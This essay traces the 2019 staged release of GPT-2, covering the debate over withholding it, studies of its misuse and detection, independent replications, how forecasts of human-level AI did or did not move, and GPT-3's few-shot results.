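Most people who argued over GPT-2 in early 2019 couldn't test the full model, because OpenAI kept it private for nine months. They judged it from published scores, samples that OpenAI had picked, news stories, and the weaker versions they could download. The model's abilities also got less attention than OpenAI's reasons for keeping it private.

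### Four models in nine months

In February OpenAI released only the smallest model, with 117 million parameters. It feared people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also held back the training code and the WebText dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that only a few could do so at first, which would leave time to discuss what laboratories should publish.

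In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no dates for the larger models and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. The term meant releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study the effects of each one before the next came out.

| Month (2019) | Model released | Who else had access to the full model | OpenAI's reasoning |
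|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117M | A few journalists | Larger models could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 345M | Partners in AI and security | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774M | Four research institutions, among others | Partners had studied misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5B | Everyone | Readers found it barely more credible than the 774M model |

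In May OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples from each of the four models under each sampling setting. Anyone could then read a large amount of the full model's writing that wasn't hand-picked, though they still couldn't prompt it themselves.

By November other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI continued its staged release anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete one. It called this its "original staged release plan", although it had announced no such plan in February.

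### What OpenAI and its partners found

In August OpenAI reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing.

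The Cornell researchers later compared three sizes on a scale from 0 to 10. The 355M model (released in May; OpenAI has since corrected its parameter count) scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Roughly doubling the size added 0.65 points the first time and only 0.19 the second. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to the risk.

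Readers found the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version, but this is weak evidence that its language ability was levelling off. Readers who skim miss errors, as Constantin noticed with the unicorn story, so a model can get better at keeping its facts straight without seeming more credible to them. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose by about three points between the same two sizes.

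OpenAI also built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa to tell GPT-2's writing from WebText. It identified about 95% of the full model's text. On a website with 10,000 comments, 100 of them written by a program, a detector that is right about 95% of the time on both kinds would flag 95 of the 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 comments that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged comments would therefore be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be useful in practice.

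Larger models' text was harder to detect, which fits with it being better written. But a detector can work without judging whether a story makes sense. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, traced much of what their detector picked up to the way a program chooses words. If the program samples freely, small mistakes accumulate and the text becomes less like human writing. If it avoids unlikely words, the text becomes too regular. A detector can find these traces in an article that a reader would believe.

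The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and showed that the model could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI found some people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone had used the model that way, though it said it couldn't know about every case. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) covers this work and also describes benefits, such as help with prose, poetry and programming.

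### From "what can it do?" to "is it dangerous?"

OpenAI briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they publish nothing until 14 February. This is a common way to publicize research, as The Next Web pointed out, but some of the journalists could also try the full model, which outside researchers could not. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that he knew of no researcher who had seen it.

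The *Guardian*'s headline was "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse." *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". OpenAI's announcement did not use the words "too dangerous". Its staff later said they were not certain the model was safe, and that they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. Mitchell called the headline "overwrought", but seven years later The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI.

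The better articles did report what GPT-2 could do. For MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), a reporter tested GPT-2 and found that its writing was often remarkably realistic but that it also produced a lot of "superficially coherent gibberish". The article quoted Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, who thought that general-purpose learning systems like GPT-2 were the future. But it opened with an invented story about Russia declaring war and was mostly about disinformation. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in the article that the technology could be used for propaganda if it matured, which he thought might take a year or two.

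According to The Next Web, coverage immediately focused on OpenAI's refusal to release the model, and few outlets reported the research for its own sake. But a model can be dangerous without being very capable. A program can fill a forum with short, varied, plausible comments without reasoning or remembering what it wrote in the previous paragraph. One that understood language well would be useless for spam if it were too expensive to run. So people who decided that GPT-2 was dangerous, or that it was harmless, had learned little about whether it was a step toward general language ability.

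### Was there anything new?

Many researchers thought the coverage was out of proportion. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in an essay that appears on Zeus News, called GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising". He wrote that OpenAI had applied standard tools to a large new dataset, and that he would have expected the same advance within a month or two from any of dozens of equally good laboratories. He argued that withholding the model made no sense because OpenAI's technology was no different from everyone else's.

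Lipton was right that GPT-2 was a larger copy of a known design, and it deserves little credit for new ideas. But for working out what language models will be able to do, a known design is more informative than a new one, because it shows what extra data and computing power achieve by themselves. Anyone with a bigger budget could repeat an improvement that came from size, whereas one that came from a clever trick might be hard to repeat.

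Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made a version of this argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. His main evidence was LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can use a whole passage to predict its last word. OpenAI reported a perplexity of 8.6 for GPT-2, against 99 for the best earlier system and between 1 and 2 for people. Zelikman accepted that most of the gain came from data and computing power, but he saw value in learning how far these could take a familiar design, especially since performance didn't seem to be leveling off.

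The gain was much smaller on WikiText-103, where GPT-2 narrowly beat the previous record holder, Transformer-XL, despite having ten times as many parameters. Zelikman replied that Transformer-XL had trained on that dataset and GPT-2 had not. Critics could therefore cite WikiText-103 as evidence that GPT-2 was a minor improvement, while its defenders could cite another test.

Jeremy Howard, whose ULMFiT had helped to establish pretraining, thought the academics were missing the point. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he agreed that the algorithm was not a leap, but argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something is possible. He had warned about the misuse of pretrained language models for some time, but few people paid attention until OpenAI showed them what such a model could write.

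Howard also said that every layperson he had talked to was stunned. A reader of Lipton's essay, who directed a research centre at Northwestern University and had published on machine learning decades earlier, was similarly surprised. He knew about word vectors but had no idea that programs could now write long, coherent passages. Lipton had followed ELMo and BERT closely, and two months earlier he had already been surprised by the long-range coherence of piano music composed by a Google model.

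By Bayes' rule, all of them could have been reacting sensibly. Lipton learned little from GPT-2 because he already expected about that much from the field, while the Northwestern reader learned a lot because he was years out of date. The reader was mostly surprised by progress made before GPT-2. News coverage reached far more people in his position than in Lipton's, and it credited GPT-2 with several years of work by many groups.

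### Publicity and openness

Critics also suspected OpenAI's motives. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, was among those who called the release an irresponsible publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought OpenAI's fears might be sincere, but that it had a habit of promoting immature work by emphasizing safety. He cited *New York Times* coverage of the unsurprising finding that a program trained to pursue the wrong goal behaves badly. Yann LeCun joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

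If OpenAI wanted publicity, that is a good reason to be suspicious of the samples it chose and the journalists it invited. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the test scores, which other groups could check by training a similar model. In practice, people tended not to separate these two kinds of doubt. One reader thanked Lipton for bringing them back to reality after they had fallen for the hype, which could have meant the talk of a robot apocalypse or the claim that GPT-2 was an important result.

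Anandkumar said that secrecy would do little to stop malicious groups, who could rebuild the model from OpenAI's paper, but would hurt students and researchers with the least access to computing power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worried that private laboratories would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less. Google had released BERT in full only months before, and other researchers were already building on it.

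EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it and keeps quiet until the company has fixed it. The term didn't fit GPT-2, because nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe fake text. EFF added that OpenAI had published only a list of possible harms, not a proper risk assessment, and that it was "hard to say just how advanced or scary" the model was because independent researchers couldn't use it.

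In The Gradient, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but knowing about Photoshop does protect people, because they stop trusting every picture. Stalin's censors could deceive people by removing his enemies from photographs partly because few knew this was possible. Zhang concluded that the best defence against fake text was for everyone to know how good it was, though he accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

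### The case for holding back

Zelikman replied that GPT-2 was dangerous less because it could persuade people of a false story than because it could make an opinion look popular. In 2017 the US communications regulator received a large number of fake public comments against net neutrality, which were detectable because their wording was almost identical. A language model could write thousands of comments that are all worded differently. Even someone who knows all about GPT-2 can't tell which of a thousand comments people wrote, so Zhang's comparison with Photoshop doesn't fit well here.

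Zelikman expected someone to post a copy of the model within months. He still supported withholding it, mainly because this made people discuss publication rules over a model with limited risks, before a more serious case came up. He also admitted that refusing outright to release GPT-2 had more emotional force than announcing a delay. This was close to the critics' complaint, but he thought the attention was worth having.

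Howard compared releasing a powerful model without warning to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare, so he thought a delay of a few months would be useful. But he expected the worst misuse to come from foreign governments, which could easily pay for their own copy, while the people trying to defend themselves would not have one. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" when asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

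When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had said it wanted to start a discussion and buy time, Lipton replied that trying to address a problem isn't the same as answering it convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was a bad way to start a serious discussion.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

Howard had estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. GPT-1 had taken eight graphics chips running for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 chips rented from Amazon for a month. A patient group could instead buy eight chips and finish in ten months for about $20,000.

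Several groups soon had their own versions:

| Model | Who built it | What it took | Full-size model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington | Two weeks on 256 cores of Google's AI chips | Withheld at first |
| GPT2-1.5B | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich | About a week on Google's chips, which he used for free | Withheld at first |
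| OpenGPT-2 | Two master's students at Brown University, with two senior colleagues | Cloud computing worth about $50,000, which Google provided | Released after OpenAI's 774M model |

Zellers and colleagues gave Grover the same design and sizes as GPT-2 but trained it only on news. It could write an article to match a given headline, date and website. People rated articles for trustworthiness from 1 to 3, giving propaganda written by humans an average of 2.19 and Grover's versions of it 2.42. The best detectors built on other models could tell Grover's articles from real ones 73% of the time, while a detector built on Grover was right 92% of the time. The team argued from this that strong generators should be released, since defenders would need them.

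In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy, posting as ConnorJL, estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on his copy. He had never worked with a transformer before. OpenAI had not published its training code, and Leahy had to guess at several settings and use a different training algorithm. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but then changed his mind. In an *Addendum*, he accepted that the model was imperfect but thought it could still save computing time for someone building a better one.

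Gokaslan and another student at Brown built a model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2. They had no experience with language models and mostly reused Grover's code, so they concluded that a great many people could do the same. They tried several times to contact Radford's team about details of the tests, without success. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' version of WebText nearly 500,000 times a month.

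By August 2019, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Simon Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that training a model as good as GPT-2 by then cost about $20.

The replications confirmed Lipton's view that OpenAI had no secret. They also strengthened the case for taking the trend seriously, because they showed that GPT-2's abilities came from a method that students could follow with enough computing power. If those abilities had depended on rare skill, there would have been less reason to expect a larger model to do better. The replicators did have the advantage of already knowing that the method worked, and Leahy's trouble suggests that the details mattered too.

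### What the delay did to the evidence

Because of the staged release, many people who tried "GPT-2" in 2019 used a much weaker model than the one in the headlines. From February to May the public had only the smallest version, which did far worse than the full model on LAMBADA and on factual questions, so anyone who tested it and found it hopeless had learned little about the full model.

OpenAI's samples pushed opinion the other way. Zhang noted that OpenAI had selected the prompts as well as the outputs. Sentences that would normally look like nonsense can pass in a story about unicorns that speak English, because the premise is nonsense too. His criticism was reasonable, but his suspicion initially went too far because he judged GPT-2's unselected writing by the wrong set of samples. After Radford pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the correct samples were much closer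 to the chosen stories. OpenAI's results mostly held up where outsiders could check them, as Zhang and the Brown team did.

The focus on danger also affected who got to study the full model and why. In August OpenAI named four research partners. Cornell was studying how easily disinformation fools people, and Middlebury was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was studying the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how to detect its writing. None of these projects tested whether GPT-2 could reason, follow a story or learn a new task. Those were the abilities that mattered for general language ability, and outsiders could study them freely on the full model only after November. Marcus published his detailed criticism two months later.

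The staged release and the publicity around it probably widened the gap between specialists' views of GPT-2 and the public's, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Specialists saw a familiar method, a press campaign and a model they couldn't test, so they had good reasons to discount the claims. The public read that the program was too dangerous to release, which suggested something far more capable than a model that gave unicorns the wrong number of horns.

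### The comparison in 2026

The episode came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2. When Anthropic later sold a version with added safeguards, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused the company of playing the media and reminded readers of 2019.

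The evidence for Mythos was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. OpenAI had listed things that people might do with GPT-2, while Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Decoder made this contrast, noting that GPT-2 had produced passable text at best. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos with early access and reported that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, though against weak defences. EFF had asked for that kind of independent testing in 2019. Without it, anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to judge what GPT-2 could do had to decide whether to believe OpenAI.

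## Did forecasts of human-level AI move in 2019?

A few people who followed AI closely moved their forecasts earlier after GPT-2. AI researchers in general did not, as far as we can tell from the one large survey that year. The evidence for both claims is thin, because almost nobody wrote down a forecast just before February 2019 and another just after. It consists mostly of forum comments, people's memories, and a comparison between 2016 and late 2019, a period in which much else happened in AI.

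### The question on LessWrong

On 15 February 2019, the day after OpenAI's announcement, a LessWrong user asked how surprising GPT-2 was, given what people had believed about the difficulty of language, and whether they should significantly change their timelines. Two people posted answers.

GPT-2 barely raised one forecaster's estimate of the chance that human-level AI would arrive within the next year. The forecaster grouped it with AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that had beaten a professional player at the video game StarCraft II three weeks earlier. In the forecaster's view, neither program reasoned about the consequences of its actions, and both got surprisingly far on simpler tricks. AlphaStar was good at judging game positions, and GPT-2 benefited because what people write next depends mostly on what they have just written. Beyond the next year, though, the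 forecaster did expect human-level AI sooner than before, because if simple tricks could do this much, adding one for reasoning might be enough.

A forecaster can consistently move their timeline for human-level AI a long way while barely changing the chance they give it for next year. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-level AI needs two more discoveries, one after the other, and that each has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of human-level AI is then zero next year and about 9% within ten years. For someone who decides that GPT-2 already supplies one of the discoveries, the chance rises to only 5% for next year but to 40% within ten years. This reasoning depends on how many discoveries remain, which nobody knew in 2019, and someone who thought ten remained would hardly have changed their forecast.

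The other respondent distrusted demos. People replied that GPT-2 had also set records on standard benchmarks. That is a fair answer to worries about hand-picked stories, since OpenAI could not pick its best attempts at a benchmark such as LAMBADA. But the records were for predicting words, so they could change the forecasts only of people who already thought prediction mattered for general intelligence.

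People discussing the staged release also pointed out that a model is weaker evidence when outsiders can't try it. Take again the person who would go from 20% to 33% on human-level AI by 2040, and suppose they gave a result like GPT-2 a 40% chance of appearing if human-level AI is coming by then and a 20% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that a laboratory without such a result would still publish an equally impressive announcement one time in five. The announcement then has a 52% chance of appearing if human-level AI is coming by 2040 and a 36% chance if it isn't. Because it is only about 1.4 times as likely in the first case, Bayes' rule implies that the person should raise their estimate only to about 27%.

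That discount should have been temporary. Anyone who held back for this reason could have finished updating their forecasts once the Brown students published their copy in August and OpenAI released the full model in November.

In another LessWrong discussion, a critic could not see why GPT-2 had surprised anyone. The critic argued that any network with enough parameters can learn any solvable problem if it trains for long enough, so learning many things badly proves little. Methods should instead be judged by how well and how quickly they learn compared with their rivals. The critic preferred architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs on a task and keeps the one that learns it best. If a GPT-2 that had trained for hours lost 99% of its chess games to a simple program that had trained for minutes on the same machine, the critic would consider it worthless as a chess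 player. Nobody had shown that GPT-2 would generalize better than such methods, and the critic thought its size and the difficulty of training it suggested that it would not.

The other person in the exchange replied that people were worried because GPT-2 was bad at everything but better than random, and they wanted to know how long it would be until something was good at everything. The person added that this might happen suddenly, or it might take a thousand slight improvements over the next hundred or thousand years.

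The critic was right that OpenAI had published no comparison of this kind. The objection is strongest against a network trained on a new task, like Presser's chess version. It is weaker against the zero-shot tests, because architecture search needs scored examples for each task, and GPT-2 wrote summaries without any, though they were poor. For a forecast of general ability, what a system needs before it can attempt a new task matters at least as much as its training time.

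### People who remember changing their minds

The most dramatic report of an update comes from a machine learning researcher who wrote a comment on the subject about three years after GPT-2. The researcher described four successive timelines:

| When | What prompted the change | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 years before the comment | Studying neuroscience | 60–90 |
| About 8 years before | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | 40–60 |
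| About 3 years before | GPT-2 | 15–30 |
| The last couple of years | Larger models, more investment and further study | 2–15 (80% of the probability) |

By this account, GPT-2 more than halved the expected wait for human-level AI, though the researcher attributed part of the change to understanding the field better by 2019. The account is a recollection, and it puts five years between AlphaGo and GPT-2, when AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol took place in March 2016, only three years before GPT-2. The researcher may have misremembered the forecast ranges too.

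Two people who commented on GPT-3 in 2020 also looked back at earlier GPT models. One had already moved to perhaps a 20% chance of AGI within 20 years and found GPT-3 roughly as expected. They reasoned that if GPT-3 was now shortening their timeline, they must have misjudged GPT-2 when they first evaluated it the year before. The other remembered the earlier models as cool but "basically a very advanced version of a Markov chain", a class of models that includes n-gram tables, and made their large update later.

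Such reports overrepresent people who revised their forecasts, because people who read about GPT-2 and kept theirs rarely post about it three years later. After GPT-3 came out, it was also easy for people to remember GPT-2 as the moment they foresaw further progress, even if they hadn't.

Forecasts written down at the time don't rely on memory, but few of them concern both GPT-2 and human-level AI. On 21 March 2019, five weeks after GPT-2 was announced, a LessWrong user predicted that a GPT-3 would appear in 2020 and would train on 400 gigabytes of text along with pictures. GPT-3 did appear in 2020, and its main source of text came to 570 gigabytes after filtering, but it did not train on pictures. The user also wrongly guessed that the public wouldn't hear of it until 2021. The prediction shows that at least one person took the trend seriously enough to forecast the next model, but someone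 could do that without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher interested mainly in robotics, did publish full timelines, but five years apart. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, and compared an old forecast with a new one:

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Irpan's date in 2015 | Irpan's date in 2020 |
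|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan had made this change before people started trying out GPT-3, so it could in principle include a reaction to GPT-2. But the essay gives broader reasons. Irpan had not allowed for better research tools, had expected progress to depend on ever more human labelling, and now attributed about 65% of progress to computing power instead of 50%. The essay mentions GPT-2 only to show how much bigger GPT-3 was. Its examples of learning without labels are GPT-3 and several image-recognition methods from the preceding months. Irpan also called the exact years a gut feeling. The essay clearly documents a move toward earlier dates but does not attribute it to GPT-2.

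### What AI researchers told a survey

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at the 2018 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They received 524 responses, 296 with usable forecasts. Most people answered between 16 September and 13 October 2019, when the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was public but the full model wasn't. A technical error had left some questions off some people's forms, so the team sent corrected ones in March 2020, and those answers also came in before GPT-3.

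The researchers asked when "human-level machine intelligence" would exist. They defined it as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Roughly half the respondents gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The rest gave the number of years until it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combined the curves into one, which reached a 50% chance in 2060.

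The 2019 forecast was essentially unchanged from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed the same kind of researchers. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they analysed the 2016 answers with their own method, and they found no statistically significant difference between the two years. Grace's team had combined the answers differently and got 2061. The 2019 date of 2060 was therefore two years later or one year earlier, depending on the method.

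The 2016 definition was harder to meet, however, because it required machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. An easier target should have had an earlier date, so the unchanged date may mean that researchers had grown slightly more doubtful, or that they didn't read the definitions closely. Answers to such surveys depend a good deal on wording that shouldn't matter. The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, from the forecasting research project AI Impacts, reported that people asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI typically said in 40 years, while people asked for the probability within 40 years typically said 30%.

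Zhang's team also had a better way to look for changes of mind. They wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and used the 2016 definition. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to complete forecasts from both years. The date by which this group gave a 50% chance of human-level AI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. These are the only researchers whose forecasts anyone recorded both before and after GPT-2 in the same words.

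With 49 people, that movement could easily be noise, and the team's main tests did not find it significant. When the team analyzed the two question formats separately, it found a significant change among people who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but not among those who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first 3% of the time in a single test, and at least one such result about 6% of the time across two tests. So the evidence that researchers grew more doubtful is weak, and the panel gives no sign that they grew less so. A shift of 14 years didn't stand out from the noise in a group this small, so a shift of three or four years because of GPT-2 wouldn't have either.

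Other surveys from the period don't help much. Toby Walsh ran one in 2017, and Ross Gruetzemacher ran one in the summer of 2018, a few months before GPT-2. AI Impacts keeps a list of them, and Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, sets several side by side:

| Survey | Who answered | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | 2061 |
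| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | 164 people from three AI conferences | 2068 (Hadshar) or 2074 (AI Impacts) |
| Zhang, 2019 | 289 authors from two machine learning conferences | 2060 |

The last two rows, from surveys about a year apart, don't show that GPT-2 led experts to move their forecasts 8 to 14 years earlier, because the surveys covered different people and asked different questions. Walsh's and Grace's results agree with Zhang's, so it is more likely that Gruetzemacher's sample was unusual than that the whole field changed its forecasts twice.

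#### Earlier novels, same horizon

Researchers did become more optimistic about particular abilities. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 the date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought this might reflect progress with transformers, and cited BERT. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 moved earlier, even though the 2019 wording was stricter. It asked when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public, while the 2016 wording asked only when it would be feasible.

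It is doubtful that GPT-2 caused the change in the forecast for novels, although it appeared between the two surveys and could write a page about unicorns. The forecast for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved even further, by 29 years, and GPT-2 could hardly count. On average, only about 37 people gave a forecast for each milestone. The change for novels was not statistically significant on either of the two tests the team used. Three other changes were significant, but only on one of the tests: those for the Putnam competition, Atari games and sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects.

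The researchers' dates for these milestones, including a machine-written bestseller, also had no detectable connection with their dates for human-level machine intelligence. Many researchers could therefore have been impressed by GPT-2's prose and concluded that novels were easier to write than they had thought, without expecting human-level AI any sooner. Constantin and Hanson had said something similar about school essays.

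The flat result for human-level AI is consistent with commenters' reports that they updated. The team combined the forecasts by taking the median of the numbers that describe each person's forecast curve, and a median barely moves when a minority changes its answers. If 30 of the 289 researchers had halved their expected wait after reading about GPT-2, and those 30 already expected human-level AI early, the combined date would have stayed about the same. The survey rules out a general change of mind among researchers, but a few dozen who were paying special attention to language models could still have changed their forecasts a lot.

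### Prediction websites

Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities people post for future events into a community forecast, should be a better place to look because it records forecasts continuously. Its *When will AI arrive?* (2017) announced a series of 16 questions on AI, partly to track how forecasts changed over time.

One question on general AI was open throughout 2019. In *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, Anthony (2016) asked whether machines would match human experts in an exam covering physics, mathematics and computer science. Forecasters have been able to answer it since 1 December 2016.

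GPT-2's effect on this question's forecast is hard to isolate, because AlphaStar's StarCraft victory came only three weeks earlier. According to Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, forecasters on the site still expected that victory to be six months away when it happened. A forecaster who raised their probability of parity that spring might have been reacting to AlphaStar, GPT-2 or both. The number of forecasters is also a problem. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed 259 AI questions on the site. He found that a typical one had 39 forecasts a quarter of the way through its life, and a typical question in the site's special AI section had 12. With so few forecasts, a handful of new visitors can move the community forecast without anyone changing their mind.

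A second question puts a loose limit on the effect. In *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, Tamay asked Metaculus forecasters whether the odds on the parity question would ever triple within two months. The rule, reproduced in Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, gives a rise from 60% to 81.8% as an example. Tamay's question was still open in the autumn of 2024, so presumably no such jump had happened by then, including in the weeks after GPT-2. But a rise from 60% to 80% in two months would not count, and neither would a shift like that of the person whose odds doubled because of GPT-2.

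Other questions on the site miss the event or cover something narrower:

- Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), now one of the site's best-known questions on general AI, opened on 18 January 2020. That was 11 months after the announcement, so it has no forecast from before GPT-2.
- Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) ran until 1 January 2020. The final median was November 2026, and forecasters gave less than a 25% chance to any date before late March 2023. The site eventually resolved the question as 7 July 2021. Nearly a year of GPT-2 had not prepared these 170 forecasters for how soon programs would write code.
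- Two questions covered a yearly contest on the Winograd pronoun problems, on which GPT-2 had set a record. Forecasters expected no great progress at one contest and significant progress at the next, which might be a trace of GPT-2, BERT or both. The organizers cancelled both contests, so nobody found out whether the forecasters were right.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, but these covered topics such as benchmark scores, supercomputers and the number of new papers. LessWrong users did not collect their personal timelines in one place until 2020, in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*. Ajeya Cotra's widely discussed forecast also appeared that year.

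Metaculus forecasters later moved their date for a more capable AGI from 2057 to 2031 within a single year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. If GPT-2 had caused a similar shift in 2019, it would probably appear even in the poor records from that time.

The best record of whether forecasts moved may have been OpenAI's internal votes. Employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that half of them bet it was likely within 15 years. That means about 2035, some 25 years before the date conference authors gave. A series of these votes could show whether the people who knew GPT-2 best changed their minds because of it. A single vote can't, because people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a laboratory trying to build it.

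## Why did GPT-3 move opinion more than GPT-2?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, fifteen months after it announced GPT-2. Like GPT-2, GPT-3 was a transformer trained only to predict the next word, but it had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many. Some people who had been unimpressed by GPT-2 changed their minds after GPT-3, though fewer did so in 2020 than it seems in hindsight. The largest changes in published forecasts seem to have come about two years later.

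### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), kept most of GPT-2's design. The researchers doubled the amount of text the model can take into account, to 2,048 tokens. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, with the rest from an enlarged WebText, books and Wikipedia. They also trained seven smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same amount of text to measure the effect of size alone.

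OpenAI tested each GPT-3 model in three ways without changing its parameters. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. OpenAI had put examples in GPT-2's prompts for only some of its tests. On the CoQA reading test, where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. On Natural Questions, where GPT-2 had answered 4.1% correctly, GPT-3 got 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with several.

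The few-shot results by size show two very different patterns:

| Parameters | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Two-digit addition | Removing stray symbols from a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100% | 67.2% |

Trivia scores rose steadily with model size, as one would expect if a larger network simply stores more facts. But on addition, the four models of roughly GPT-2's size or smaller scored between 2% and 4.5% with no clear trend, so their results alone gave no reason to expect a perfect score from a larger model.

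A model could in principle pass an addition test by memorizing sums from its training text. To check for this, Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their test and found 17 of them. GPT-3 got 80.2% of the three-digit problems right, far more than memorizing those 17 could explain. Its mistakes included forgetting to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was calculating, if unreliably. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and 9% on five-digit ones.

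GPT-3 still had odd gaps in its abilities. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance, however the researchers phrased the question. When given a word spelled backwards, it could hardly ever spell it correctly. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, it averaged 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system.

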